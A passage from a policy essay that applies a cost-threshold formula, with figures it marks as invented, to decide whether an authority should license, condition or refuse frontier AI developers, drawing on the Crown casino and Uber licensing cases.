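*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

Suppose that refusing a fit developer would cost $10 billion, and that an unfit one has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that does $3 trillion of damage, so the expected damage, *H*, is $30 billion. The authority should then refuse any company whose probability of unfitness is above 10 / (10 + 30), or 25%. In the earlier invented figures, a company with one material breach had a 33% probability of being unfit, so it would lose its licence.

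Suppose the authority can attach conditions, such as outside testing and a supervisor with a veto, that cut *H* to $10 billion. The threshold rises to 10 / (10 + 10), or 50%, and the same company should get a licence. If the conditions cost $1 billion per licensed company, fit or unfit, the threshold falls to 45%.

| Applicant (invented figures) | Probability of unfitness | Expected cost of refusing | Expected cost of licensing freely | Expected cost of licensing with conditions |
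|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept its commitments | 13% | $8.8 billion | $3.8 billion | $2.3 billion |
| No record at all | 20% | $8.0 billion | $6.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
| One material breach | 33% | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion | $4.3 billion |
| Concealed a breach | 71% | $2.9 billion | $21.4 billion | $8.1 billion |

On these figures, the authority should attach conditions to every licence it grants, including one for the company that kept its commitments, and refuse only the company that concealed a breach. The table probably overstates the benefit of conditions in the last row, because supervision works less well on a company that hides things. Alder is in that row, so the authority would refuse it, though Alder could apply again after removing the executive who still approves its safety reports.

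The results depend heavily on *H*, which nobody can measure. If an unfit developer has a 0.1% chance of causing the catastrophe, *H* is $3 billion, and without conditions the threshold is 77%. If the chance is 10%, the threshold is about 3%, and no company in the table would get an unconditional licence. People who disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is will therefore disagree about whom to refuse, even if they interpret a company's record the same way. Officials who use the formula at least have to state the value of *H* they are relying on.

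The formula also explains what the regulator in Melbourne was doing. The Special Manager reduced *H*, which made it safer to let Crown continue, and Plan B reduced *C*, the cost of removing Crown. If a similar plan cut *C* for an AI developer from $10 billion to $5 billion, the threshold without conditions would fall from 25% to 14%. A developer that makes itself hard to replace raises *C*, so an authority should require a handover plan from every licence holder before it has any complaint against them.

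### If every leading applicant has a record

A few companies develop most frontier models, so an authority that refused every applicant with a proven breach might have almost nobody left to license.

The formula gives a misleading answer if officials apply it to one company at a time. A refused developer's customers can switch to another developer, which keeps *C* fairly low, unless officials refuse all of them. Suppose *C* is $10 billion for a single refusal but $50 billion per fit company if the authority refuses all four leading developers. The threshold without conditions then rises from 25% to 63%. Four companies that each have a 33% probability of being unfit would fail the test individually, yet refusing all four would be a mistake. It would be better to decide the leading applications together. Deciding them in order of arrival would also be unfair, because the first company would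 face a stricter test than the last.

*H* can change too. Four unfit developers racing each other may be more than four times as dangerous as one, and stopping all of them would end the race, at least in that country. It would also be a moratorium on frontier AI. Someone who thinks the danger is great enough could reasonably want one, but a legislature should decide on it openly rather than let it result from four licensing decisions.

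The authority also should not deem a company fit just because its record is the least bad. The Victorian Government suggests that regulators consider conditions they can enforce on every licence holder as an alternative to a fitness test. For frontier AI, these might be outside testing and protected access for inspectors. The authority would then use each company's record to decide what further conditions to impose, such as a shorter licence or a supervisor with a veto. It would reserve refusal for companies that had deceived officials or had failed under earlier conditions.

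### Newcomers and moving abroad

A developer that has never made a commitment hasn't shown that it can keep one. In the table it sits between the company that kept its commitments and the one with a breach, but inexperience could make its true position worse. Its early models may be less dangerous, which lowers *H* for a while, so an authority could license it up to a certain level of capability and reassess it before it goes further.

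Officials should also examine the people behind a new developer as well as the company, because the executives of a refused developer could start a new company with the same staff and investors but no record of broken commitments. A similar problem arose in the London gaming clubs case.

Developers would probably warn that refusal would only send the work abroad. Uber could not serve London's passengers from another country, and Crown could not move its Melbourne casino, but an AI developer can train a model in one country and sell access to it in another. If the licence covers sales as well as training, a company that leaves also gives up its customers at home, which would be a serious loss for most of the leading developers. It would also have to find computing power, electricity and staff elsewhere.

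Still, some work might move elsewhere, and foreign rivals might take over the rest. *H* should therefore include only harm that refusal would prevent. If 60% of the $30 billion in harm would happen anyway, *H* falls to $12 billion and the threshold without conditions rises from 25% to 45%. If the company would move somewhere with much weaker supervision, refusal could increase the danger, and licensing the company with strict conditions would be safer.

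Any developer can make this argument to any government, whether or not it plans to leave. Finkelstein did not accept Crown's predictions of financial ruin without direct evidence, and noted that the lawyers' letter contained nothing about discussions with Crown's lenders. An authority could similarly ask a developer for direct evidence that it plans to leave, such as contracts for foreign data centres, the number of staff who have agreed to move, and a licence or an offer from the other country.
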